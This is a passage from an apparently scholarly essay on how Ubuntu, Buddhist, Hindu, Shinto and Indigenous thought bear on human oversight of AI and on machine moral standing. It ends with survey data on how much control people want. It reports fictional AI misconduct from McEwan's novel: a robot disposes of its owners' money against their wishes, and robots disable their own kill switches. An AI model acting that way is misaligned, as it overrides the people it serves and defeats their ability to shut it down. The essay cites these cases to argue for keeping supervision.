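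### Pressure on dissenters

The family in the school example might accept the plan because of the new bus, or because it could not bear to be the only one still objecting. A consensus rule formally gives everyone a veto, but also makes dissenters more conspicuous than a secret ballot would. Afrika Techno Policy describes a feminist criticism by Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), who argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. African women are often harmed by the mines and electronic waste sites that the AI industry depends on, and their objections may get little attention if men define what harmony requires.

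Gyekye replies that people never belong wholly to their community. They can step back from its values, criticise them and sometimes reject them, and cultures change because some people do this. He argues that a community which suppressed individual talents and rights would also damage its own development. But he allows communities to override some rights occasionally to protect the common good, without saying precisely when. Officials could use this exception to justify silencing a critic of their new AI system. Gyekye also acknowledges that several African leaders after independence, including Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor, seemed to support a more extreme communitarianism, and that it isn't clear which version the traditions contain.

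Metz offers firmer protection, holding that agents must respect a human right even when violating it would bring slightly better results overall. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Oyowe objects that a theory which treats communal harmony as the most fundamental value cannot support individual freedom. Metz answers that Oyowe has misread him. Metz's recent work bases dignity on each individual's capacity for harmony, so a town may not sacrifice one resident to make the others friendlier.

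This answer works well for a critic whom the town wants to punish, but less well for someone who just wants to be left alone, because a theory that bases dignity on the capacity for relationships gives weaker support to the freedom to avoid them. Practical safeguards could partly compensate for this weakness. Residents could object anonymously, and the minutes could record disagreements. Anyone who rejected the group's settlement could take her case to an official from outside the town.

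### Slowness and scale

Mhlambi accepts that Ubuntu would slow AI development. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), he says a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", and that this is fine because developers should focus on the dignity of everyone affected. This is persuasive for a town that has not yet bought a system, but much less so for a claimant whose benefits stopped last week and who needs a quick decision or a temporary payment while others discuss the rules.

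The number of people involved is a greater difficulty. Two hundred villagers can talk until they agree, but a national benefits system may have millions of users who will never meet. They would have to send delegates, which brings back the representative democracy that van Norren contrasts with Ubuntu. This supports Matolino's broader criticism, in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015), that Ubuntu no longer fits modern conditions, either as a way of life or as an ethical theory. His criticism applies most strongly to consensus and less to group complaints and repair, which can work among strangers, as the Ogoni case partly shows.

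### Vagueness and the claim to speak for Africa

Yilma considers Ubuntu too vague to guide AI policy. It isn't clear how a developer should build the proverb "a person is a person through others" into a product, and the word "Ubuntu" has meant different things in different places and periods. The proverb became the popular description of Ubuntu only in the early 1990s. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa and colleagues try to derive virtues and procedures from Ubuntu. But Yilma finds values such as solidarity, harmony and hospitality too generic and not distinctively African.

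Metz had already discussed the charges of vagueness, collectivism and anachronism in *Ubuntu as a moral theory in South Africa* (2011), where he points out that critics cannot consistently make all of them. If Ubuntu can mean anything, for instance, it cannot also be clearly hostile to individuals. His main answer is to state a definite principle, which he argues explains many parts of South Africa's Bill of Rights and helps with disputes over land reform, political power and deadly force. This answers the charge of vagueness for his own theory, but it does so partly by leaving out God and the ancestors, so believers for whom these are central may not recognise the theory as Ubuntu.

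Ubuntu also cannot represent a continent of 55 countries. Yilma notes that even its defenders place it mainly in southern Africa, and that South Africa's 1993 interim constitution mentioned it but the current one does not. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review, lists other African values that global AI ethics neglects, such as *Ujamaa*, a socialist idea of cooperative economics, and *Umunna*, which centres on family and social ties. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that treating Ubuntu as Africa's only contribution hides a long line of thinkers who wrote about movement and encounters with others.

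Metz can accept most of this. He calls an idea African if it has recurred among many sub-Saharan peoples over a long time, even if not every African holds it, and he offers his theory to people everywhere. A government that wants to base oversight on its own citizens' values must do more. Ghanaian regulators, for instance, could defend a group's right to complain with Gyekye's Akan sources instead of a Nguni proverb, but they would still have to persuade Ghanaians who are not Akan.

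## Buddhist, Hindu and Shinto accounts of the self, and the moral standing of machines

Buddhism teaches that nobody has a lasting self. This seems to undermine the liberal case for human oversight of AI, which relies on people being able to govern themselves. Buddhist writers on AI nevertheless want firm limits on it. The teaching also makes it harder to deny machines moral standing on the grounds that they lack a self, since people lack one too.

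### No-self, dependent arising and intention

The Buddha lived around 450 BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, and wanted to free people from suffering. He divided a person into five kinds of changing events: bodily form, feeling, perception, mental habits and consciousness. In a discourse translated on Access to Insight, he gives two reasons why none of them is a self. If consciousness, for example, were my self, I could decide what it should be like, and I can't. Consciousness also keeps changing and brings distress, so it makes little sense to call it "my self". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha (c. 500s B.C.E.)* explains that, on this view, selves are evolving processes constrained by their past.

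Dependent arising is the teaching that things come about under certain conditions and stop when those conditions stop. Craving depends on feeling, for example, so someone who learns to notice a pleasant feeling without grasping at it can weaken the craving. Many modern writers take the teaching to mean that everything is interdependent. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology holds that the teaching applies primarily to experience, and asks how the modern ecological reading relates to the original meaning. Buddhist writers on AI often rely on the modern reading.

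The Buddha also identified karma with intention (*cetana*). A surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone with a knife, but their acts differ morally because their intentions differ. If a lending system has no intentions, its refusals have no moral quality of their own, and what matters is the intentions of the people who built it, bought it or left it running.

If actions are passing events and nobody performs them, it is hard to see how anyone can later deserve their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* and Finnigan's *Karma, Moral Responsibility, and Buddhist Ethics* (2022) both discuss this problem. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, answers it with the story of a man who steals mangoes and argues that they are not the mangoes the owner planted. The king would punish him anyway, because the stolen fruit grew from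 the planted fruit. On this view, causal continuity is enough for responsibility, even if nothing stays the same. By the same reasoning, a lender could not escape a complaint because it had retrained its model since refusing the loan.

The Buddhist emphasis on intention doesn't settle who should compensate victims when nobody meant any harm. An engineer who made an honest mistake may have little bad karma, but a family that lost its home because of the mistake still needs money. Islamic jurists addressed this problem by separating compensation from sin. A Buddhist country would likewise need an ordinary law of damages.

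### Reducing suffering and training attention

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, thinks most AI ethics guidelines list principles without a theory to support them. Thailand's guideline, for instance, puts economic competitiveness first. *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI* (Hongladarom, 2024) starts instead from the fact that all sentient beings want happiness and want to avoid suffering. Hongladarom traces suffering to the mistaken belief that things have a fixed nature of their own. People who no longer believe this about themselves have less reason to put their own gain first. CamTech University (2025) in Cambodia, which has founded a Center for Buddhist AI Ethics, also draws on non-self and interdependence.

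In the podcast interview *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (The Good Robot, 2022), Hongladarom warns against developers who wall themselves off from others and use technology only to enrich themselves. He wants legal rules strong enough to deter abuses of facial recognition. But he concedes that a Buddhist code for AI would look much like European ones, with privacy, transparency and accountability, though it would pay more attention to inequality. Buddhism therefore mainly changes the justification for these rules.

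Those grounds do not settle every case. If a welfare agency found that hearings distressed more people than they helped, a liberal would still say that each claimant is owed one. Hongladarom criticises utilitarians for caring only about pleasure and counts spiritual suffering as well, but he does not explain how to weigh one person's suffering against another's.

Peter Hershock's argument in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025) starts from attention. Apps compete for people's attention, and what people look at reveals what matters to them. Companies use this information to predict what people will want next, then encourage that want until it becomes a habit. Hershock argues that someone who cannot direct her attention cannot form her intentions freely either, and then "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves". Since intention makes an act moral, she is losing the ability on which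 her moral life depends. Hershock does not need to assume a sovereign self, because he treats freedom of attention as a skill that people acquire through effort.

In Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, Hershock calls AI systems "karmic intermediaries" because they increasingly interpret and carry out people's intentions. He also doubts that individual choice offers much protection. In *AI, Consciousness, and the Evolutionary Frontier*, Hershock (2025) points out that people who refuse to own a smartphone still cannot opt out of a society where it is nearly impossible to rent a car without one.

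This calls for a different kind of oversight, in which overseers question the goal designers give a system, preferably before its release. If a video app keeps a teenager watching until two in the morning, it may be working exactly as its designers intended, and an overseer who looks for errors will find none. Hershock's argument also applies to the overseers' own work. He wants technology to foster concentration and to support intelligent human practices instead of gradually replacing them. A caseworker who approves 300 recommendations a day can hardly concentrate on any of them, so a rule based on his view might limit her caseload.

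Hershock connects these worries about attention to a theory that the brain does not cause consciousness, which he describes as one Buddhist perspective among others. A regulator can share the worries without accepting the theory. It is harder to decide who should judge which kinds of attention are good. A government could ban a satirical video channel as a distraction, so restricting the techniques companies use to hold attention would be safer than judging what people watch.

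### One's own duty in the Bhagavad Gita

Most Hindu schools, unlike Buddhist ones, believe in a lasting self (*atman*). But in the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, the god Krishna warns people not to think of themselves as the sole authors of their acts, since the agent is only one of five factors behind every act. When the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his relatives, Krishna tells him to do his own duty (*svadharma*) without attachment to the results, and says it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. An official could conclude that an AI system's greater accuracy does not by itself entitle her to hand over a judgement that belongs to her post. However, the *Gita* ties duties to the four classes of Hindu society, and B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked it for defending caste. A modern version would have to attach duties to posts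 that anyone can hold. It could also build on the end of the dialogue, where Krishna tells Arjuna to think over what he has heard and then do as he wishes.

### Shinto and Japan's robots

Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, honours *kami*, the spirits or sacred powers that believers find in trees, rocks, animals and people. According to a popular explanation, Japanese people accept robots as companions because *kami* can also inhabit manufactured things. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson wrote in 2010 that robots are "living things within the Shinto universe".

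Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, criticises her and others for this. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and the picture of it as a peaceful nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, who linked it to national identity. The usual examples are also weak. Scholars have cited a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as evidence of Shinto animism, but its makers designed it as a Buddhist monk. One of them praised it for never forgetting an anniversary and for performing the service for free. Factories held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s and dropped them as robots became common. If belief in *kami* had motivated the ceremonies, factories should have held more of them as the number of robots grew.

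Robertson is also a leading critic of the politics behind Japanese robots. In an interview with Daniel White, she said that because robots are so expensive, their makers depend on state and corporate money and tend to build conservative values into them. She uses the term "retro-tech" for advanced technology that serves traditionalism, according to a review in Lateral. One of her examples is the government's Innovation 25 programme, according to the Anthropology Book Forum's *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. Gygi connects the animist story to immigration. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pledged 2.39 billion yen for nursing-care robots, which could have made the mostly Filipino nurses in elder care unnecessary. If Japanese people naturally feel at home with robots, a policy of keeping foreigners out can look like respect for tradition.

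Gygi thinks robots can seem alive because of particular encounters, often ones in which a machine does something unexpected. At a meeting of people who owned AIBO, Sony's robot dog, one dog pushed its head through a paper screen. Its developers would have blamed a sensor, but its owner put it down to a mischievous personality. In another case, a disabled visitor wept with relief because the android ASUNA looked at them steadily and had no hidden judgements. The visitor valued the android for having no mind, which fits poorly with the idea that people welcome robots because they sense a spirit inside.

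The AIBO story should worry anyone who designs oversight, because an overseer who is fond of a machine may excuse a fault as a quirk. Surveys can help to answer the separate question of whether people in Japan want less human control over AI.

### What could give a machine moral standing

Buddhists distinguish a skilful means (*upaya*), which helps people towards enlightenment, from a virtuous friend who guides them. An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center discusses whether AI is a means or a friend, citing Xian'er, a Chinese robot monk developed as a skilful means to attract visitors to a temple. The answer matters morally because people can have obligations to a friend that they do not have to a means.

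Many people hold that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Buddhists can largely agree, since their compassion extends to all sentient beings. In 2022 Hongladarom saw no possibility of a machine becoming conscious soon, while Hershock holds that consciousness does not require a self. Sentience in machines is difficult to test for, because a chatbot trained on human writing can produce moving sentences about pain whether or not it feels any.

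The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh avoids the need for such a test by arguing that a robot's moral status emerges from how people and robots live together. On his view, this explains how people experience machines better than a list of inner properties does. Some Indigenous writers go further and discuss kinship with machines. But a company can design a toy to win a child's affection, and it seems wrong for a product to gain moral standing through good marketing.

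*The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) offers a relational view based on Ubuntu and applies it to robots from two novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl and becomes part of her family. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and reasons better than the couple who own him. He reports the woman for lying in court to convict her friend's rapist and gives the couple's money to charity, and the man destroys him with a hammer. The paper concludes that Klara is a person but Adam is not, because he cannot live in community with human beings. Kantian or utilitarian standards would count Adam as a person but might exclude Klara.

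This verdict on Adam is hard to accept. If he could suffer, hitting him with the hammer wronged him whether or not anybody loved him. Jecker and Atuire soften the conclusion by allowing that beings who are not persons can have a lesser moral status. Still, their view could count against a machine that exposes wrongdoing, as a good Confucian minister would. They also limit what machines can gain, since they would save a human before a future robot, other things being equal, even if the robot related to people better than any human could.

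*Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham 2023, first published in 2021) draws a conclusion more favourable to machines from Metz's theory. On that theory, a person must be able to care about others and act with them as a "we", and typical human beings must be able to care about and identify with that person in return. Wareham argues that an AI system could in principle meet both conditions, although they seem to favour humans. Audiences already sympathise with robots in films, and some people treat real ones as partners. Wareham also separates the threshold for basic rights from personhood as moral excellence, whereas for Jecker and Atuire moral status rises and falls with how well a being relates to others. Wareham's approach is safer because someone who behaves badly keeps their basic protection.

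Wareham would give machines the benefit of the doubt about moral standing. He argues that denying standing to slaves and women was far worse than the ancient Egyptians' mistake of giving too much of it to cats. He also thinks a machine could hardly fake care for others consistently. He cites a calculation that, to pass as a thinking device, an unthinking one would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. This is evidence against a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a giant table. A language model instead generates its replies from learned patterns, so its fluency does not settle whether it feels anything.

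The comparison with Egyptian cats also leaves out a risk, because an AI system, unlike a cat, can decide who receives a pension. If moral standing meant that nobody could switch a system off, granting it by mistake could be very dangerous. Wareham's caution is acceptable only if people can go on supervising a machine that has moral standing.

### The comparison with children

Children have full moral standing and are still supervised. Parents decide when a six-year-old goes to bed and stop her from running into the road. Wareham asks researchers to consider how people might welcome AI persons much as they welcome new human ones. A child's standing limits how adults may treat her, but it gives her no authority over other people, and nobody would let her decide a neighbour's benefit claim. So even if scientists discovered that an AI benefits system could suffer, claimants would have a case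 for a human overseer. The overseer might have to avoid painful tests, or save a copy of the system before shutting it down.

Moral agency would raise a harder question, because a machine that could act for reasons and answer for its conduct would resemble an adult, and building it to obey could resemble slavery. In *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*, Chimakonam (2024) uses African ethics to consider machines with a human capacity for moral judgement. In the University of Oxford's *I am because you are*, the literary scholar Nedine Moonsamy draws on Louis Chude-Sokei's claim that the concept of personhood developed in response to slavery. She argues that the history of treating some races as less than human directly shapes how people relate to AI.

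Adults who are moral agents accept supervision. A senior surgeon can stop a junior one in the middle of an operation, and a higher court can reverse a judge. But surgeons and judges chose their work, can object to an order and can resign. A machine that was a moral agent would have a claim to similar freedoms, and having paid for it would not by itself entitle its owner to give it orders.

The comparison with children fails at several points. Parents supervise children largely for the children's own good, whereas people oversee AI mainly to protect others. Quarantine is a closer comparison in this respect. Someone carrying a dangerous infection has full moral standing and may have done nothing wrong. A health officer may still confine them if the evidence of danger is good enough, but must release them once the danger has passed.

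Parents also know roughly how children develop. Billions have grown up, so a country can set the age of majority at 18 and be right often enough. AI systems have no comparable record, and a new version can have abilities that the last one lacked. They may also be harder to control than children. In McEwan's novel, eleven of the robots disable their own kill switches. Limits set in advance would therefore have to replace much of a parent's supervision.

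Developers also shape what a system wants far more directly than parents shape a child's wishes. A company could train a system to welcome every order, then cite its contentment as evidence that obedience does it no harm. Stoljar's concern about preferences formed under oppression seems relevant, although a new system has no earlier wishes for training to suppress.

Colonial rulers often described the adults they governed as children, which gave them an excuse to postpone self-government indefinitely. The owners of an AI system with moral agency would have the same temptation, and a financial reason to give in to it. They might also declare a system mature too early, to save the cost of supervising it. An outside body with no stake in the company should therefore decide when to relax supervision and review that decision regularly. While the evidence remains poor, that body would have good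 reason to keep supervision in place, because people can loosen control later but may be unable to regain it.

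## Indigenous peoples' claims to collective authority over AI

Many Indigenous peoples claim authority over any AI system that uses their data, language or land. They hold that the people concerned should oversee the system under its own law, and that review by a state official does not replace this. France would similarly object if German regulators decided which systems could run in France, even if those regulators were excellent. The claim favours local decisions, as Catholic subsidiarity does, but its defenders say they never gave up this authority, so they are not asking the state to delegate it. They also have practical reasons to distrust the state, since it often took the land or suppressed the language.

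Indigenous peoples do not share one philosophy. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) puts the global Indigenous population at over 370 million, in more than 90 countries and with more than 5,000 distinct cultures.

### Protocols for AI

In 2019, 35 people, most of them Indigenous, met in Honolulu to discuss what their relationship with AI should be. They included Hawaiian, Māori, Cree, Lakota and Aboriginal Australian technologists, artists and scholars. A smaller group then drafted the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). The paper states that a single Indigenous perspective "does not exist" and that none of its contributors speaks for their community.

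The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper defines protocol as a community's rules for starting and maintaining relationships, whether with other people or with animals, rocks and wind. Its guidelines recommend that developers design a system in partnership with a specific community, answer to that community first, and base the system's governance on the community's protocols. They also recommend that the community control how others collect, analyse and use its data, and that ethical review cover the hardware, from the mining of its materials to their return to the earth.

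Many participants worried that outsiders would misuse traditional knowledge, so the group kept the audio recordings of the meeting private. They also agreed that everyone would check the paper before publication and withhold anything that should stay within the group.

The guidelines are clearer than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act about whom an overseer must answer to, but less clear about what powers oversight includes. For example, they don't specify whether a community may shut a system down. The contributors called them a first version and expected each community to adapt them.

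### Kinship with machines

The workshops grew partly out of *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay that proposes bringing AI systems into a circle of relationships that already includes animals, plants and stones. The essay objects to treating machines as tools or slaves, partly because the habit of mastery also damages relations between people. Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota authors each wrote part of it.

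Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, starts from the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose buried body the taro plant grew. People tend the taro, and it feeds them in return. Arista judges relationships by *pono*, roughly "rightness" or "balance". She finds today's AI out of balance because people imagine it as a tool or slave that increases its developers' wealth and standing.

Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, describes the *huŋká* ceremony, which makes two people relatives. Anyone who wants to take part should first consider whether they can provide the feast and gifts. Kite's grandfather taught her that stones are ancestors who see and know things. She argues that because computers are made of materials from the earth, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. An overseer who accepted this would have to consider the people and land around a mine as well as the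 system's output.

In early 2018, Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, proposed accepting AI as kin to a dinner party of mostly Native friends. Most of them opposed the idea, some vehemently, and one wrote to him afterwards that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, instead began working out how to address an AI system as a younger sibling or an older sister. He would conditionally accept one as kin, but thought many Cree people would refuse. Pechawis believes the machines are kin, but he fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" that repeat their makers' mistakes with less accountability.

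An AI system accepted as kin could still have an overseer, as a child does, so kinship does not determine who may stop a machine. The duty to give something back offers some protection against companies that market a product as family, since a company that takes recordings and returns nothing has not met the conditions for becoming a relative. It is harder to say what people would owe the machine. Lewis and colleagues accept that turning such concepts into software specifications will take a long time.

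### Consent, control and withdrawal

A people gives free, prior and informed consent when it agrees without pressure, before a project starts, and knowing what the project involves. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) applies this standard to data, and recognises both collective and individual rights to it. A developer who wanted to train a speech model would therefore have to ask the people before collecting recordings, and the people could refuse. They would thus take part in the decision to build the system, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns oversight of a system in use.

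The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to Carroll and colleagues, Indigenous and allied researchers drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in 2018, then asked Indigenous leaders and scholars for comment. The researchers wanted to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database could meet all four FAIR principles without benefiting the tribe whose data it holds. Under CARE, data from Indigenous peoples must benefit them, and they set the rules for its use even when a government or university holds it. Those who use the data must build respectful relationships with these peoples, who judge the harms and benefits by their own values.

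*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) gives an example of collective benefit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Māori tribes obtained vaccination rates for small neighbourhoods and used them to decide where to send their outreach workers. Kukutai also explains that the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, which Māori data organisations and tribal leaders say include data.

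Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori should govern Māori data under *tikanga*, their customary rules and practices. A related principle is *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) contrasts with ownership. Guardians have duties to ancestors and descendants, so they may not dispose of a recording as if they owned it. As a form of oversight, guardianship continues after the first consent. The guardian decides on each new use and can stop an existing one, at least while the guardian still holds the data or the finished tool.

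### Te Hiku Media's speech models

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes. Its staff have recorded Māori speakers since 1990. In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met at a *marae*, a communal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that set the direction of the station's digital work. The staff later built speech recognition software, at first because transcribing the archive by hand took so long.

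Te Hiku does not release its data openly, and its staff follow tikanga when deciding on requests for access. According to Kukutai, anyone who wants to connect software to its language tools must sign a legally binding agreement. The agreement forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the tools to build other collections of Māori language data.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station's language specialists held back a model that had improved on the usual measure. Over several versions, the team had increased the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and cut the share of wrong words from 27 to 10 per cent. The model still lost text when the speaker changed. A new version largely fixed this and made fewer errors overall.

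The specialists then read its transcripts. In the Far North, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier versions had still written the standard spelling. The new one did so only some of the time, and turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. It also confused two words that mark tense, but the specialists would have tolerated this because either word could be grammatical. They would not release a model that failed to recognise the speech of the five tribes it was meant to serve.

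The engineers suspected 930 hours of English audio they had added, in which an "h" sound usually goes with the letter "h". They balanced it with about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial data that switched between languages. The error rate fell further, and the specialists agreed to the release.

A state official would probably have approved the earlier version, since its score had improved. The episode is good evidence that speakers can catch a fault that a general measure misses, but it is a single case, reported by Te Hiku's own staff. The specialists were also under little pressure, because they only had to delay a release, not give up a large contract. They worked for the developer, so any independent check on them has to come from the trustees who represent the five tribes.

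Other Māori projects have taken a similar approach since. In November 2025, Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* described Te Hiku's plan to let smaller Indigenous language communities build speech tools on its platform, Papa Reo, while keeping control of their data. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan's team used an unrestricted award from Google to build a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. In February, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reported that the voice was close to public release. By May, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), Keegan had decided not to release the model publicly and was discussing with three iwi how they could replace the university as its guardians. A Wellington company had donated web hosting and computing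 power for a year. After that, someone will have to pay for them, and the guardians will have limited control over the model if they cannot afford to run it.

### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

Signing the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) is voluntary for government agencies. For human oversight, signatories commit to naming a contact for public questions, giving people a way to challenge decisions, and explaining what part humans play in them. They also commit to embedding "a Te Ao Māori perspective", meaning a Māori view of the world, in how they develop and use algorithms. They do not have to apply the charter to an algorithm unless they rate it as high risk.

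Because the two commitments are separate, the official who hears a challenge need not be Māori or answer to any iwi. In its *Submission on the Algorithm Charter* (2020), Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, had told the government that it saw a critical need to uphold Māori rights and interests when agencies use algorithms. The final charter states that it "cannot fully address" Māori data sovereignty.

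The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) found that 27 agencies had signed the charter and that almost everyone supported it. Many agencies did not know how to carry out the commitment on Māori perspectives, and they kept turning to the same few experts. No body oversaw the charter. The review's instructions excluded evaluating outcomes, so it does not show whether any Māori claimant received a better decision.

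Progress since then has been slow. In *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, an analysis with checks up to December 2025, johnielb sorted the review's recommendations into seven groups and found only two complete. Three, including the proposal for an oversight body, showed no public sign of progress. The government has appointed a panel of AI experts, but the panel has no oversight powers. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for the national forum of tribal leaders, has written its own model for Māori governance of AI and called for an urgent overhaul of the charter to match it. The charter's record suggests that agencies can promise to include a people's perspective without giving that people any power to decide.

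### Who speaks for a people

A developer who wants a people's consent has to know whom to ask. Carroll and colleagues distinguish Indigenous peoples and nations, which hold the rights, from Indigenous charities, businesses and health providers, which have no sovereignty of their own. Under this distinction, a developer does not obtain a people's consent by hiring an Indigenous consultant.

Even "Māori" may be too large a group for collective authority over AI. Te Hiku answers to five iwi in the Far North, and Keegan told 1News in *"What is real?"* (2025) that he wanted voices for particular dialects instead of a generic "pan-Māori" one. Taiuru, who writes on Māori data, questions whether the term "Māori data sovereignty" is suitable and has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) likewise holds that the rules peoples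 design locally remain vital alongside the international principles.

Local authority is easier to apply to a dialect or a tribal archive than to a national health system, which holds records on members of many iwi. Some iwi may agree to a use that others refuse. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities can attach to research data, including one for cases where several communities have rights. Researchers who see this label know to ask more than one community, but it cannot settle a dispute between them. A workable rule might let each iwi decide about its own members' data and require developers to leave out the records of any iwi that refused.

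Disputes about who represents a people do not refute its claim to authority over AI, just as a contested election does not refute a country's right to govern itself. But these disputes let a developer negotiate with whichever faction is most agreeable. A people would be safer if it chose its representatives by its own procedure before any company made an offer.

### Members who disagree

Some members of a tribe will want more privacy than their leaders do, and others will want to share more. If consent is both a collective and an individual right, a tribal council cannot hand over a woman's medical records against her wishes. But requiring both kinds of consent does not help a man who wants a commercial app to transcribe his grandmother's tapes if the tribe objects. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, an interviewee, Shedlock, argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently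 collective because many people hold it at once. This argument is convincing for a genealogy or a ceremonial chant but much less so for the grandmother's recipes, so the tribe's veto should depend on what the tapes contain.

Distance can also exclude people. Te Hiku reports in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that 84 per cent of its iwi members live outside the Far North, so they could easily be left out of decisions made at local meetings. People who are not members have even less say. Carroll and colleagues count information about non-Indigenous residents of Indigenous communities as Indigenous data, but those residents may have no vote in the body that controls it.

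A people can also misuse its authority. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group published a short story by Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, about a future independent Hawaiʻi that makes every visitor use an AI guide. In the story, the state penalises people for speaking other languages in most public settings and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Even if a people fully controlled such a system, individuals could still need a way to challenge it.

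### Models trained on the open web

These arrangements work when a developer has to ask for the data. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours, about 0.2 per cent, were in Māori. Members of the Papa Reo team objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask who gave the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to build on it and release the result.

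OpenAI can supply speech software trained on Māori recordings to the whole world, which a student who learns the language from them cannot do. This difference weakens the defence OpenAI could offer, that the recordings were public and anyone may learn Māori by listening to them. Public posting also doesn't establish consent, because the person who uploaded a recording may not be the one speaking in it, and one speaker's permission cannot cover an interest that belongs to the group. The claim to collective authority is strongest for sacred knowledge and for recordings that elders made for their own people. It is weaker for everyday speech that adults chose to post publicly, especially as the experts Chandran cites accept that speech technology can help revive a language.

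Māori claims to collective authority have little support in law. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Te Hiku's agreement binds only those who sign it, and a company can collect recordings from the web without signing.

Withdrawing data is even harder once a model is public. *Māori language governance & removal*, a post by the user mmitchell on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed working with Māori on acceptable uses of their data, then retraining and re-releasing OpenAI's Whisper model without the Māori recordings. A reply pointed out that the request was attached to an English-only version of the model. Even if OpenAI had retrained every version, copies already downloaded would have kept working. A people can therefore effectively withdraw its data only from a model the developer still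 controls, for instance by having the recordings left out of the next version. For downloadable models, it has to be able to refuse before training begins.

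## Do people in different cultures want different amounts of human control?

Liberal philosophers might expect people to want control over the machines that affect them, while some Confucian and Indigenous writers put relationships first. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to ask ordinary people what they want, but they have mostly asked Americans, Europeans and Chinese about control. Most respondents in every country surveyed want human control. Chinese respondents want it somewhat less than Americans and Europeans do, and it is unclear how much of this difference comes from culture.

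### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It starts from a distinction in cultural psychology between two models of the self. People with an "independent" model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, while people with an "interdependent" model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans, the interdependent model more common among Chinese people, and a mixture of both among African Americans.

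In a pilot survey, participants looked at pictures of a person and an environment joined by two arrows of varying size, and picked the one that showed their ideal. A score of 1 meant that the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62. The difference between the two American groups could easily be due to chance.

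The main survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one future AI system that managed a home, looked after people's health, supported a team at work, taught, protected wildlife or checked a production line. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the system did and to feel connected with it, on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important").

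| Average rating out of 5 | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
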